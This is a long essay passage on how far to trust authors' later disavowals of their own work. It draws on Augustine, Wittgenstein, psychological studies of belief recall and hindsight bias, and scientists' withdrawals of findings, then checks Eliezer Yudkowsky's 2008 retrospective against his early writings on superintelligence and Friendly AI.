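The most thorough model of an author reviewing his own work is the *Retractationes*, which Augustine, bishop of Hippo in North Africa, wrote in 426 and 427. He went through his books in the order he had written them and covered 93 works, but did not live to do the same for his letters and sermons. The title is better translated as "reconsiderations" than "retractions", because he defends many passages as well as correcting others. He typically explained why he had written a book, quoted a passage that now bothered him, and said what was wrong with it or how he wanted people to take it. He asked people to read the books in that order too, so that they could see his progress.

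In some entries of the Retractations, Augustine plainly admits error. In his early comments on Paul's letter to the Romans, he had treated faith as something people contribute themselves, but he now held that it was a gift from God. He wrote that he had not yet looked into the matter carefully enough. A historian can use a statement like this directly because it includes the claim, the text and the reason for the error.

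Augustine's entry on *On Free Choice of the Will* needs more caution. Pelagius, whose teaching on free will Augustine opposed, had quoted the book in his own support. Augustine replied that he had written it against the Manichaeans, who believed that evil had a source independent of God. The book was about where evil comes from, so he had had little reason to discuss God's grace. Instead of admitting an error, as he had before, he was now saying that Pelagius had misread him. That is a claim about both the text and his earlier beliefs, and he had an obvious interest in making it. To his credit, he quoted passages from the book that readers could check. Scholars still dispute how much his views had changed.

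Augustine also did not assume that authors have special insight into their own work. He found his early book on the immortality of the soul so obscure that he could hardly understand it himself. He had meant to destroy an unfinished commentary on Genesis, but kept it as a record of his first attempts to interpret scripture.

Ludwig Wittgenstein left a much shorter disavowal. His *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) set out a theory of how language represents the world. In the preface to the *Philosophical Investigations*, dated January 1945, he wrote that since returning to philosophy he had been forced to recognise "grave mistakes" in the earlier book. He still wanted to publish the two together, because he thought readers could understand the new ideas properly only against the background of his old way of thinking.

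Wittgenstein does not list his mistakes in the preface. Readers have to find them in the book, where he sometimes quotes the *Tractatus* to criticise it and once refers to its author in the third person. The preface is therefore less informative as a notice than one of Augustine's entries. But in it Wittgenstein tells readers to keep the old text beside the new one, which Yudkowsky does not do in his blanket notices.

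### When to defer

The best argument for deferring to a disavowal is that attributing a view to someone who has dropped it misleads people. Someone who reads "Yudkowsky opposes the regulation of AI" will expect him to vote, advise and argue accordingly, and will be wrong. The sentence is false even if it comes with an accurate quotation from 2001. A critic who knows about the disavowal and leaves it out has deceived the reader.

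The best argument against deferring to an author's disavowal is that no later statement changes what the author once believed. Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation in a text he published on 15 June 2001. If a disavowal could undo that, authors could rewrite the history of their own opinions, and nobody could study how people change their minds, because there would be no record of what they used to think.

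Both arguments are sound, and they don't conflict, because one is about the present and the other about the past. The disavowal refutes "Yudkowsky opposes regulation" but not "In June 2001 Yudkowsky opposed regulation." Much of the quarrel over disowned texts would go away if people dated the views they cite and described them in the past tense.

A more radical argument for deference takes literally the idea that the young author was a different person. If he was, nobody should blame the older man for what the younger one wrote. But the older man would also lose his special standing as a witness to what the younger one meant or felt, and his account would be worth about as much as a well-informed friend's. An author can't use the argument to escape responsibility for a text and still expect readers to take his word for what it meant.

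Adding a date doesn't settle the conflict when an author denies ever having held the earlier view, as Auden did when he said he had never believed his own lines. The historian then has to weigh the author's word against whatever evidence survives from the time, and how much weight that word deserves depends partly on how well people remember what they used to think.

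## How well people remember what they used to believe

Psychologists study how well people remember their old opinions by recording what they think, waiting until some of them have changed their minds, and then asking them what they said the first time. People may remember an old opinion as closer to their present one than it was, or as further from it. An author describing what he believed in his youth could honestly make either mistake.

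### Remembering too little change

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students what they thought about busing, the policy of sending children to schools in other neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. According to *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), the students then discussed the question in small groups. The members of each group agreed with each other, except for one person who was working for the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to what they now thought than to what they had first written. The second stage of the experiment came only a couple of weeks after the first questionnaire, according to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* (2007).

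People might remember a factual belief better than a view on a policy such as busing. Wolfe and Williams tested this with 128 undergraduates, of whom 72 believed that spanking was an effective way to discipline a child and 56 did not. The students rated their belief on a nine-point scale early in the term. Seven to eleven weeks later, each read a one-sided article of about 1,900 words, which supported the belief of half the students and opposed that of the other half. Those who read an opposing article were more likely to change their minds, and students' recollections of their earlier beliefs leaned towards what they now believed. The error did not depend on how well they had understood the article. Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because few of the students had children, so they would not be strongly committed to their belief. The students are therefore a poor match for an author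 who had organised his life around the belief he was recalling.

The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) used a survey in which a group of Americans answered the same political questions in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 answers. On most of the issues, the recalled answers were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their actual 1973 answers.

People also misremember what they did. In *Does ticket splitting decrease the accuracy*, Schoen (2011) reports that many voters, when asked how they voted last time, name the party they prefer now. This finding comes from studies that questioned the same people repeatedly in several democracies. Researchers who rely on such answers overestimate how loyal voters are.

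Some of these mismatches may have arisen because people had no settled view in 1973 to remember in 1982, not because their memory failed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) point to Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some political questions vary almost randomly from one survey to the next. Unsettled views are less of a worry with *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky revised many times before he finished it.

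### Remembering a forecast

The experiment closest to the case of an early AI forecaster concerns President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Two weeks to several months later, they gave the students a memory test they hadn't mentioned before. The students had to recall their estimates or, if they couldn't, give the figures they would have given at the time. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

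Fischhoff and Beyth compared 116 students' original figures with the ones they later remembered. They classed a student as biased if more of the misremembered figures had moved towards the outcome than away from it, so random errors would make about half the students look biased. For events that the students believed had happened, about three quarters of the students were biased, with 67% biased after two weeks and 84% after several months.

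The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence repeats the 84% figure in a book for analysts. The figure is the share of people who erred in the expected direction, though it is easy to misread as the size of the error. It includes one class twice because it answered about both trips.

For the size of the error, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical remembered figure for each original forecast. The table gives values calculated from those lines:

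| Original forecast | Typical recollection if the student thought it had happened | Typical recollection if the student thought it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

These figures are rough, since a few of the points used to draw the lines are based on five judgements or fewer. But the middle column shows how a forecaster can honestly remember having expected something he once thought unlikely. The students still tended to rank the events correctly from memory, but the 30-point gap between forecasts of 20% and 50% shrank to about 11 points in their recollections.

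The effect was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of students were biased in the expected direction, hardly better than chance, and in the class asked about both trips, roughly 60% leaned the other way. Yudkowsky's target in *The Plan to Singularity* was a superintelligence by 2010, and nobody built one. If he now recalls how likely he thought it was, the Nixon experiment gives little reason to expect him to err in a particular direction.

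Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people start from their present state of mind and try to adjust back to the earlier one, but stop too soon and so forget how often events surprised them. The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had taken place. But going by the probabilities they remembered giving, hardly any event they had rated below 30% had happened.

Writing down their forecasts did little to protect the students from this bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked people who had made no predictions what they would have said before the trips, and found about the same bias. Writing a forecast down is useful because someone can look it up afterwards. Yudkowsky recommends this in his post *Hindsight bias*, and the early documents serve the purpose well, whatever their author now thinks of them.

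Other studies have also found this effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 scholarly papers on it and report it among young and old people around the world and in judgements about labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses.

### Remembering too much change

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed a theory in 1989 that explains why people sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate how much their views have changed. As Wolfe and Williams explain it, people who want to recall an old attitude start with their present one, ask themselves whether they are likely to have felt the same way at the time, and reconstruct the old attitude to fit. The students in the busing experiment assumed that their views were stable, so they missed the change. Someone who assumes that he has changed should remember a bigger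 difference than there was.

*Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), an earlier paper by Michael Conway and Ross, found the same mistake among students who had applied for a study skills course. The students rated their skills, and then some took the course while others stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards, those who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them, while those on the waiting list made no such consistent error. The course did not improve anyone's grades, but the students who took it seem to have assumed that it had helped and adjusted their memory of their starting point to match.

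People may also exaggerate how much they have changed because it flatters them. Wilson and Ross (2001) argued in *From chump to champ* that people keep a good opinion of themselves by disparaging who they were long ago. In two of their studies, participants criticised their distant past selves more than their present ones. A third study found the same effect even though ratings that participants had made of themselves at the earlier time showed no actual improvement.

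This happened even with the recent past, as long as it felt distant. Lawson's *Change Over Time* describes one of the experiments, in which participants rated themselves on twelve characteristics as they were now and as they had been two months earlier. Wilson and Ross told some of them to think "all the way back" to the beginning of term, and told others to think of the same date as a point in the recent past. Only the first group rated their earlier selves lower. Participants saw less change in their acquaintances over the same two months, which suggests they weren't just assuming that everybody improves.

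Yudkowsky calls his younger self "a different person" on his homepage, which makes the past feel about as distant as it can. The experiment suggests that this distance could lower his opinion of his younger self, regardless of what he wrote then, but it can't show that this has happened in his case.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for hindsight bias. In 2005, Lawson tried to reproduce it with 80 students at an American college over three and a half months, and found no overall tendency to rate the earlier self lower. Her participants rated their past selves slightly lower on good qualities, but not on bad ones. Her study is an unpublished student paper with a modest sample, so it doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that the effect may be small or depend on details of the procedure. Wilson and Ross also worked with Western participants, as *Cultural Discrepancies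 in Self-Appraisals* points out.

Their explanation is also open to dispute. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, offer one that does not involve vanity. They assume that good qualities are more common than bad ones but that bad ones are more varied. A quality someone has kept over the years is therefore likely to be good, while one that sets the earlier self apart is more likely to be bad. On this model, people who look for differences between their past and present selves will judge what they find more harshly than people who look for similarities.

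All three accounts apply to stories of conversion. The author assumes that he has changed, because the change is his subject. If the new view is wiser, the change reflects well on him. He is also looking for differences, since a page about what he still believes would interrupt the story. He therefore probably remembers his old view as cruder and less doubtful than it was, and the change as more sudden. Such stories tend to leave out details like Yudkowsky's hedges in *Singularity Analysis*.

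An author may exaggerate how foolish his old view was and also understate how long he held it. If he has held his new view for years and thinks that events have proved it right, he may remember reaching it earlier than he did. A reader can check separately how extreme the old view was and when it changed, because a mistake about one is little evidence of a mistake about the other.

### Scientists who withdrew their own findings

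An author's recollection can be useful even when memory is poor, because he knows things about his work that nobody else does. The best collection of examples comes from psychology. In 2016 Dana Carney published a statement that she no longer believed in the effects she had reported from "power poses", and disclosed details of the method that had not been public. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which her statement prompted.

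The organisers invited psychologists to write about one of their own published findings that they no longer trusted. The study had to report a new empirical finding, and the author had to have lost confidence in its main result, mostly because of theoretical or methodological problems with the design or analysis. The author also had to take responsibility for the errors. The organisers turned away authors who had changed their minds only because others had failed to repeat the result, since they wanted the cases that were most embarrassing to admit.

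The 13 statements submitted are itemised retractions, each about a different article, in which the author names the claim and says what is wrong with it. Christopher Chabris, for example, had reported that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. He disclosed that he and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding unusual trials and picked one that suited their hypothesis. He added that the claim might still be true, "but not because of our experiment". Julia Strand found that a timer in her software had slowed the responses in one condition and produced her result.

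In seven of the 13 statements, researchers admit to something like what Chabris described, running or reporting analyses selectively until the results looked good. Readers could hardly have learned this from the articles. Rohrer and colleagues therefore distinguish the special access to information that an author clearly has from special authority over the finding, which they doubt authors have.

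Even these careful statements have gaps where memory failed. Richard Lucas, who lost confidence in his study of what extraverts enjoy, wrote that he did not remember how he and his co-author chose the sample sizes. He could still criticise the samples as too small because the article gave their sizes.

The tone of the statements varies too. Tal Yarkoni called most of the conclusions of one of his early papers "absurd on their face" and his explanations ludicrously naive. A reader might discount this because people tend to disparage their past selves, but Yarkoni also says that he chose a statistical threshold more or less arbitrarily, and he explains why a small study exaggerates its effects. Readers can evaluate those specific criticisms whatever they make of his tone, which they can't do with a sweeping notice such as "completely obsolete".

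Rohrer and colleagues suggest giving some weight to the fact that an author has withdrawn a finding, even if he adds no new information. Authors are usually biased in favour of their own studies, so one who has turned against his own must have had strong reasons. This argument works well for a paper that the author's reputation still depends on. It is weaker for a text from his youth that he has long since put behind him, because he may gain more from showing how much he has learned since then than from defending it.

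The project also included an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, mostly at universities in Europe and the United States. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether their case counted. Only 17% of the losses of confidence were on public record. Scientists who disclosed one publicly usually did so at a conference, on social media or in a later publication, where a reader of the original article would not see it.

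Of those who had kept quiet, 68% said they did not feel sure enough, 46% thought speaking up was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, 33% were afraid of hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how people would see it. Respondents could give more than one reason. The organisers advertised the survey on social media and mailing lists, and scientists with doubts may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages don't describe scientists in general. Yudkowsky is unusual in having posted a notice, and if the true figures are anything like these, a text without one may well be one that its author no longer believes.

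### What a recollection can add

All of these experiments differ from the case of an author looking back on a whole body of work. Most covered weeks or months. Markus's study covered nine years, which is closest to the seven between *Creating Friendly AI* and Yudkowsky's retrospective posts of 2008, and none of the experiments tested memory over twenty years or more. The participants were often students with little at stake. They also had to answer from memory, whereas an author can reread his old files before he writes. If he does, his account is partly based on those documents, and others can check that part by reading them.

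The results are also averages. About a quarter of the students in the Nixon experiment did not show the bias even for events that they believed had happened, and no one can tell from the figures which group a particular author would belong to. Nor do the results give any reason to call an author dishonest for misremembering what he used to believe, since they suggest that such mistakes are to be expected. Goethals and Reckman's students misremembered their earlier answers even though the researchers had told them that they would check their recollections against the original questionnaires.

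A dated text should therefore count for more than a later recollection as evidence of what an author believed at the time. If he remembers having no doubts in 2001 but a document he wrote that year expresses some, the document is right, unless there is reason to think he expressed them only to be polite. If he remembers having doubts where the text is confident, he may have had them, but the text doesn't confirm it.

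An author's recollections are more useful for learning about reasons and circumstances he never wrote down, such as why he dropped a project or whose objection stayed with him. Chabris's account of how he chose his results is one example. Without it, readers would have only the published analysis. Such accounts can also be wrong, since an author may give a reason that makes sense to him now. They are more trustworthy when they are specific and when other evidence, such as an old draft or a colleague's letter, supports them.

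## Checking the author's later account against the record

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of posts on the group blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote them to teach readers how someone who prides himself on careful reasoning can stay wrong for years, using himself as the example. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he said he wanted to "leave a trail" to the place he had reached by accident, so that others would need less luck to get there.

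Yudkowsky's posts are easier to test than most memoirs because he apparently wrote them without looking at his old work, so a match between his account and an early document is some evidence that he remembered well. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he said that he didn't trust his own reassembly of the old pieces, and that rereading his early writings would be too painful. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he added that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year".

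In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote speeches for his earlier selves, whom he called Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on. After the longest speech, he complained about how difficult the paragraph had been to write, so nobody should quote it as a text from 1997.

The posts also exist in two versions, because Yudkowsky's blog posts later became a book. Most changes in the book version of *My Best and Worst Mistake* are harmless, such as "last chapter" in place of "yesterday". But in the book version of *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Eliezer2000 reflects that a donor is "paying for MIRI right now", although the institute didn't take that name until 2013, 13 years after the scene is set.

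### The story he told

By his own account, Yudkowsky began with an idea of intelligence that he refused to define. He had seen AI researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, build a crude program that reasoned logically, and announce success. He also doubted that intelligence had any simple mathematics. This kept him reading about brains and evolution when he might have rushed to build his first bright idea, which is why he called it one of his best mistakes as well as one of his worst. It also let him reason about superintelligence with very loose concepts.

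In 1997 he had what he took to be a proof that building a superintelligence was right. In 2000 he noticed a small gap in it and began to design a fallback morality for the AI. *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a discussion page for the next post in the story, dates that post to 24 September 2008 and describes the fallback as a "line of retreat". Because Friendly AI started as a contingency plan, he could doubt the proof a little at a time. In the post he regretted this, because one large shock might have made him rethink everything, while a series of small ones let him repair his reasons and keep the plan. In 2001 he still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money.

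He gave up his earlier view in 2002, when he started to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a narrow set of outcomes, whatever they are. He looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out the human race.

### The early argument for building a superintelligence

The argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* has six steps, one of which he left unstated at the time:

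1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a value of zero, and this possibility makes no difference to any choice.
3. We can therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
4. People have argued about the question for so long that it is probably too hard for them, but a superintelligence could answer it.
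5. A superintelligence that worked out what was right would be bound to do it.
6. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

The arithmetic in the second and third steps is sound. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. The expected value of building a superintelligence is *p* × V(build) + (1 − *p*) × 0, and the expected value of not building it is *p* × V(not build) + (1 − *p*) × 0. The difference is *p* × [V(build) − V(not build)], so as long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't affect which choice is better. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that zero is not special here, because a case in which every outcome was equally meaningful and worth 100 would also cancel. He took this as a sign that he had mistakenly thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, rather than a way of comparing preferences.

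He later rejected step 5. He had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that grasps it, and had assumed without noticing that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind must be what people mean by "right". That left two cases, one in which the superintelligence finds out what is right and does it, and one in which nothing matters. Building it could not make things worse in either. Without the assumption there is a third case, in which people have real preferences and the superintelligence doesn't share them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance of the first case, worth 100, a 30% chance of the second, worth 0, and a 20% chance of the third, in which it destroys everything people care about, worth −1,000. The expected value of building it is then 50 + 0 − 200, or −150.

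He left out the same case in his reply to critics. He had argued that anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right. If nothing was right, he reasoned, there was no reason not to build it.

He also answered the claim that an "ought" can only follow from another "ought". By the same reasoning, he replied, causes can only come from earlier causes, so nothing exists. He concluded that existence, consciousness and morality were linked problems beyond human understanding, perhaps involving unknown physics, and he took this as another reason to build something smarter.

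### What he had written in 1998

*Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky's reply to Max More, is a good test of the memoir because he wrote it only about a year after "Eliezer1997". Parts of it match the memoir closely. He listed "Life is meaningless" among the possible outcomes of the Singularity, gave it a moderate probability, and remarked that for obvious reasons it cancels out when deciding where to put effort. He named the qualia of pleasure (what pleasure feels like from the inside) as the most plausible candidate for a goal with objective value. In 2008, working without notes after ten years, he remembered them as "one of the best candidates" for something intrinsically desirable.

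His memory of step 5 is less accurate. He wrote in 2008 that his younger self had not even thought to state the assumption behind it, but in 1998 he had argued at some length for something close to that assumption. He wrote then that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths last better than lies in a superintelligent mind. He imagined an AI with one set of goals that it can justify and another that is arbitrary. Both sets have to survive each time the AI redesigns itself, and if the arbitrary goals fade at any stage, the AI has no argument that would bring them back.

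A goal with a 90% chance of surviving each redesign has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty of them. Yudkowsky didn't do this calculation, but he put 85% odds on there being a point past which the justified goals are certain to win, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. Even without such a point, he thought their victory was "near-certain". If that means 95%, he gave the arbitrary goals less than a 1% chance overall.

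The argument is weak because it treats redesigns as accidents that happen to the AI. An AI that chooses its own redesigns will protect its present goals, as the machine with three supergoals does in *Creating Friendly AI*. So by 2001 Yudkowsky had published a good technical reason to reject step 5. In his 2008 account, he describes the error mainly as a confusion about the word "right" that lasted until 2002.

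He also remembered himself as more carefree than he had been. In his 24 September post, he wrote that he had grown up assuming any movement towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger", and had built his strategies on that assumption. But in *Singularity Analysis* he had reduced the fate of humanity to three questions: whether superintelligences would still need to use matter and power efficiently, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed resources and didn't value us, "we're dead". If they valued us and used no force, we could live in simulated worlds until we grew up. If they neither needed our atoms nor cared about us, they would probably leave us alone. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the arguments changed from month to month.

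He had even begun to correct himself. He admitted that he had said the Powers, Vinge's word for superintelligences, would be ethical without knowing what "ethical" meant or realising that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity down for spare atoms. He still expected a superintelligence to do what was right, but he was unsure whether anyone would survive its doing so, and he was willing to accept either answer. So by 1998 he was writing about extinction as a possibility, though he did not yet think it might be a mistake.

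He came closest to that fear in an entry called "Weird motivations", where he considered that superintelligences might, despite everything he knew, end up with arbitrary goals, including goals programmed by humans. He rated this "very slightly plausible", called it incredibly dangerous, and told everyone not to try it. Three years later he was writing a manual for programmers who wanted to give an AI the right goal. In 2008 he recalled, correctly, that Friendly AI had played no part in his strategies before 2000, but he didn't mention that he had considered human-chosen goals and thought they were the hazard.

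### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), challenged step 5 on the Extropians' mailing list on 6 December 1998. According to a later description of the thread, Yudkowsky had argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. He later developed this into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

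Bostrom's message came well over a year before Yudkowsky's first remembered doubt and about four years before the break, but Bostrom has no part in Yudkowsky's 2008 account. In that account, the first doubt came when Yudkowsky asked himself whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life is meaningless. He does say in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he was skilled at refuting people who argued against him, and Bostrom may have been one of them.

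The omission need not be unfair. Bostrom's objection was about what would motivate the machine, while the question of 2000 was about what people would want and whether that gave them a reason to oppose the project. Yudkowsky could have dismissed the objection and later reached much the same conclusion by considering the question. People who dismiss an argument quickly are unlikely to remember ten years later who made it. Still, someone who knows only the 2008 posts will think he found the problem without help, although the message is evidence that he had at least been offered help.

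Anyone relying heavily on the exchange should read the messages in the list's archive. The description comes from a 2022 dispute over whether Bostrom got his main ideas from Yudkowsky, and in such a dispute it is easy to make a 1998 remark sound more like the later thesis than it did at the time. The order of events is also uncertain, because *Singularity Analysis* gives only the year 1998. Yudkowsky may have corrected himself about ethical Powers before or after Bostrom wrote.

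### The first doubts

A detail in *That Tiny Note of Discord* helps to date the first doubt. Yudkowsky thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over it. But if people had wishes that held even in a meaningless world, they would have a reason to fight for a rival project that respected those wishes. He saw that he could easily answer that respecting anyone's wishes isn't right in a meaningless world either. He says he didn't take this way out, partly because he was a perfectionist and partly because of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and presumably didn't want to die. He felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should actually be doing what he thinks he is doing.

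The institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky turned to "Friendly AI" that September. If he has remembered the thought about Atkins correctly, he probably had it that summer. The documents fit that date well, but none of them contains the thought.

The hedge about "super-ethical" beings in the revised *Principles* shows the doubt clearly in print by April 2001. Yudkowsky asked outright in the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI* whether an AI's actions would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". Both texts fit his recollection that in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as something to do just to be sure.

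He also recalled that in 2001 he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The comic dialogues in *Creating Friendly AI* show that he could at least imagine such a machine. He may have remembered himself as a little more naive than he was, which is a common mistake when people describe how they changed their minds.

### The open-source plan and regulation

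In the post of 24 September, Yudkowsky credited his 2001 self with one improvement, giving up the 1999 idea of an open-source AI project. The reason he gave in his September 2000 notice on *The Plan to Singularity* was that a small team might manage without open-source help. Readers of the later post will naturally take the change as the one good result of his new caution, because he mentions it straight after a passage about abandoning the assumption that AI was safe.

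He also remembered that he had still thought of openness as good and secrecy as bad. Yet he wrote in the notice that the institute did not currently plan to work in the open. The two statements may be compatible, since he released the draft of "Friendly AI" for public comment. He may have wanted to be open about ideas while keeping the program private.

His memory of his views on regulation matches the record. He said he had responded to his own doubts by rehearsing the standard arguments against banning or controlling a technology, as the minus signs in *Creating Friendly AI* would suggest. He added that he still thought those arguments more or less correct, although his old hopes for science and private industry now seemed equally wrong. That remark is itself contemporaneous evidence that he did not yet favor government control in September 2008, which is useful to anyone tracing how he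 came to call for a worldwide moratorium in 2023.

### The missing timetables

Yudkowsky later recalled that he was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnological weapons would arrive first, but he said almost nothing about the dates he had in mind. He came closest in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, where he describes his 2000 self worrying that somebody may invent a real lie detector before the Singularity, "sometime over the next thirty years". In January 2000, he had published a plan with a target of 2010, and preferably 2005.

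He could have aimed for 2010 and still thought that it might take until 2030. *Singularity Analysis* is also loose about dates. If programmers turned out to be very efficient, he wrote, an AI of roughly human ability might run on the internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later. But nothing in the posts suggests that he had ever named a year as close as 2005. A missed target would have been a good example of overconfidence, although 2010 was still more than a year away when he wrote the posts.

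The 1998 thread complicates even the account of Yudkowsky's hurry. According to the same later description, Bostrom said that the 150,000 people who die every day had to be weighed against everyone who might yet live. Yudkowsky thought that after billions of years, the probability of success mattered more than a delay of centuries. His stated position therefore already put success ahead of speed. He was in a rush because he believed that waiting would lower the odds, and his strategy depended on this belief about other technologies.

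### The break in 2002

*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the end of the process. Yudkowsky had put the draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* online, and a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether his idea of AI was staying too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. He changed his view because of a science-fiction story that he never finished. Its plot turned on a physical effect that forces a certain outcome, along with the earlier events that lead to it, without any thought or evolution behind it. He now had three things that narrow down the future: human intelligence, natural selection and the device in his story. He generalised from these to what he called an optimization process, which can aim at anything.

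He later decided that his old design would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The 1998 essay helps explain why, because it has the AI act on "interim" goals until it discovers the real one. Tools are useful for almost any goal, so an AI still looking for its purpose would presumably collect them, and it might never stop if there was no purpose to find. In 1998 he had assumed that a superintelligence would fall idle if it became convinced that everything was pointless.

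In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this look back to late 2002. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought it had mostly happened about a year earlier, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". The public draft appeared in April 2001, so the commenter's date for it is a little early. The relief may also have been about something else, since a friend who was already worried would have been glad to see Yudkowsky start work on the problem, whatever he still believed about his old plan.

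A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found more useful evidence in a text from 9 December 2002. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year, but that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after the realisation, and the text shows both an interest in another route and his old sense of urgency.

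The cutoffs in his two blanket notices are better evidence for the date. They also rely on his memory, but he probably wrote both notices before the posts, when his memory was fresher.

Yudkowsky was more tentative about the moment than people who repeat the story. He wrote that he would choose this one "if I had to pick a moment". The summary reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, which dates the post to 25 September, omits this qualification and states that he realised his mistakes when he imagined an optimization process.

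The table compares the 2008 account with the earlier texts and messages.

| Subject | Confirmed by the record | Dated or framed differently in it | Absent from the retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moral argument | The meaningless case cancels out; pleasure as the best candidate for a real good | He argued in 1998 that justified goals would win, where he later recalled an unstated assumption | The odds of 85%; his own technical counterargument of 2001 |
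| Danger to humanity | He accepted that the right outcome might include extinction | Extinction is among the outcomes in 1998, before the first doubt he remembered | The warning against giving an AI human-chosen goals |
| Who objected | Other people argued with him | Bostrom's message of December 1998 comes before the question he remembered asking himself in 2000 | Bostrom |
| Open-source development | He gave it up | September 2000, and to save resources | The reason he gave at the time |
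| Regulation | He still opposed it in 2001 | No clear difference | His advice to evade it |
| Timetable | He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology | A target of 2010 in the year when he remembered thinking of thirty | The target years |
| The final break | The cutoff years in his notices fit late 2002 | One witness puts it about a year earlier | The message of 9 December 2002 |

### What only he could know, and what he chose to tell

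The 2008 posts are most valuable where Yudkowsky reports things that no document of the time could contain. He published nothing in 2000 about the excuse he had declined to use, and nobody else could have reported that an unfinished story gave him the idea of an optimization process. The old texts also don't explain why *Creating Friendly AI* combines a grave warning with a plan to proceed at full speed. He later explained that he had added the warning to an existing strategy without reconsidering the strategy. This is convincing because the notice of September 2000 and the start of the Friendly AI paper fall in the same month. Within weeks he concluded that a seed AI would be easier to build than he had thought and began to write about how one might go wrong.

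Readers could still check some of this. Atkins might remember what he was told about the project's risks when he agreed to fund it. Gilliam's question may be in a mailing list archive. A dated draft of the story would be better evidence for the year of the break than anyone's memory.

Nearly every episode in Yudkowsky's later account ends in a lesson, and the lessons affect what he included. He concluded from the refusal to define intelligence that what you end up doing matters more than your clever reason for doing it, and from the cancelling argument that a good excuse for skipping rigour does not protect you from the result. He wrote *That Tiny Note of Discord* partly for would-be AI builders who had their own excuses for ignoring Friendly AI. He therefore gives excuses a great deal of space and his own earlier caution very little. A reader would hardly guess that he repeatedly conceded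 in *Singularity Analysis* that Max More might be right.

Yudkowsky did try to avoid one kind of distortion. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* opens with a man who called himself a villain and lamented that he had almost destroyed the world, after Yudkowsky had half persuaded him to take Friendly AI seriously. Yudkowsky described that reaction as a trap he himself knew better than to fall into.

The form of the story also makes his later view look like the truth he was heading for all along, as readers noticed at the time. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that not every mind is an optimizer, that he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become one, and that a simple formalism is no reason to build the thing it describes. Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't optimizers of this strict kind, but stood by the insight. Under *My Best and Worst Mistake*,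 another reader remarked that people like to believe their errors turned out for the best, and proposed testing this by asking whether the Yudkowsky of 1999 would have been just as confident that he had ended up in a better position than his self of 1996. *Singularity Analysis* suggests that he might have been, since in it he was already correcting an earlier claim of his own with apparent satisfaction.

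In 2008 he wrote "that was my mistake" and traced, year by year, how one set of beliefs grew into the other. By July 2026 he had reduced that story on his homepage to the lines about a different person. The homepage doesn't contradict the facts in the older account, but anyone who reads only the homepage won't learn that the one person became the other, or how.

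## Whether disowned forecasts count in judging their author now

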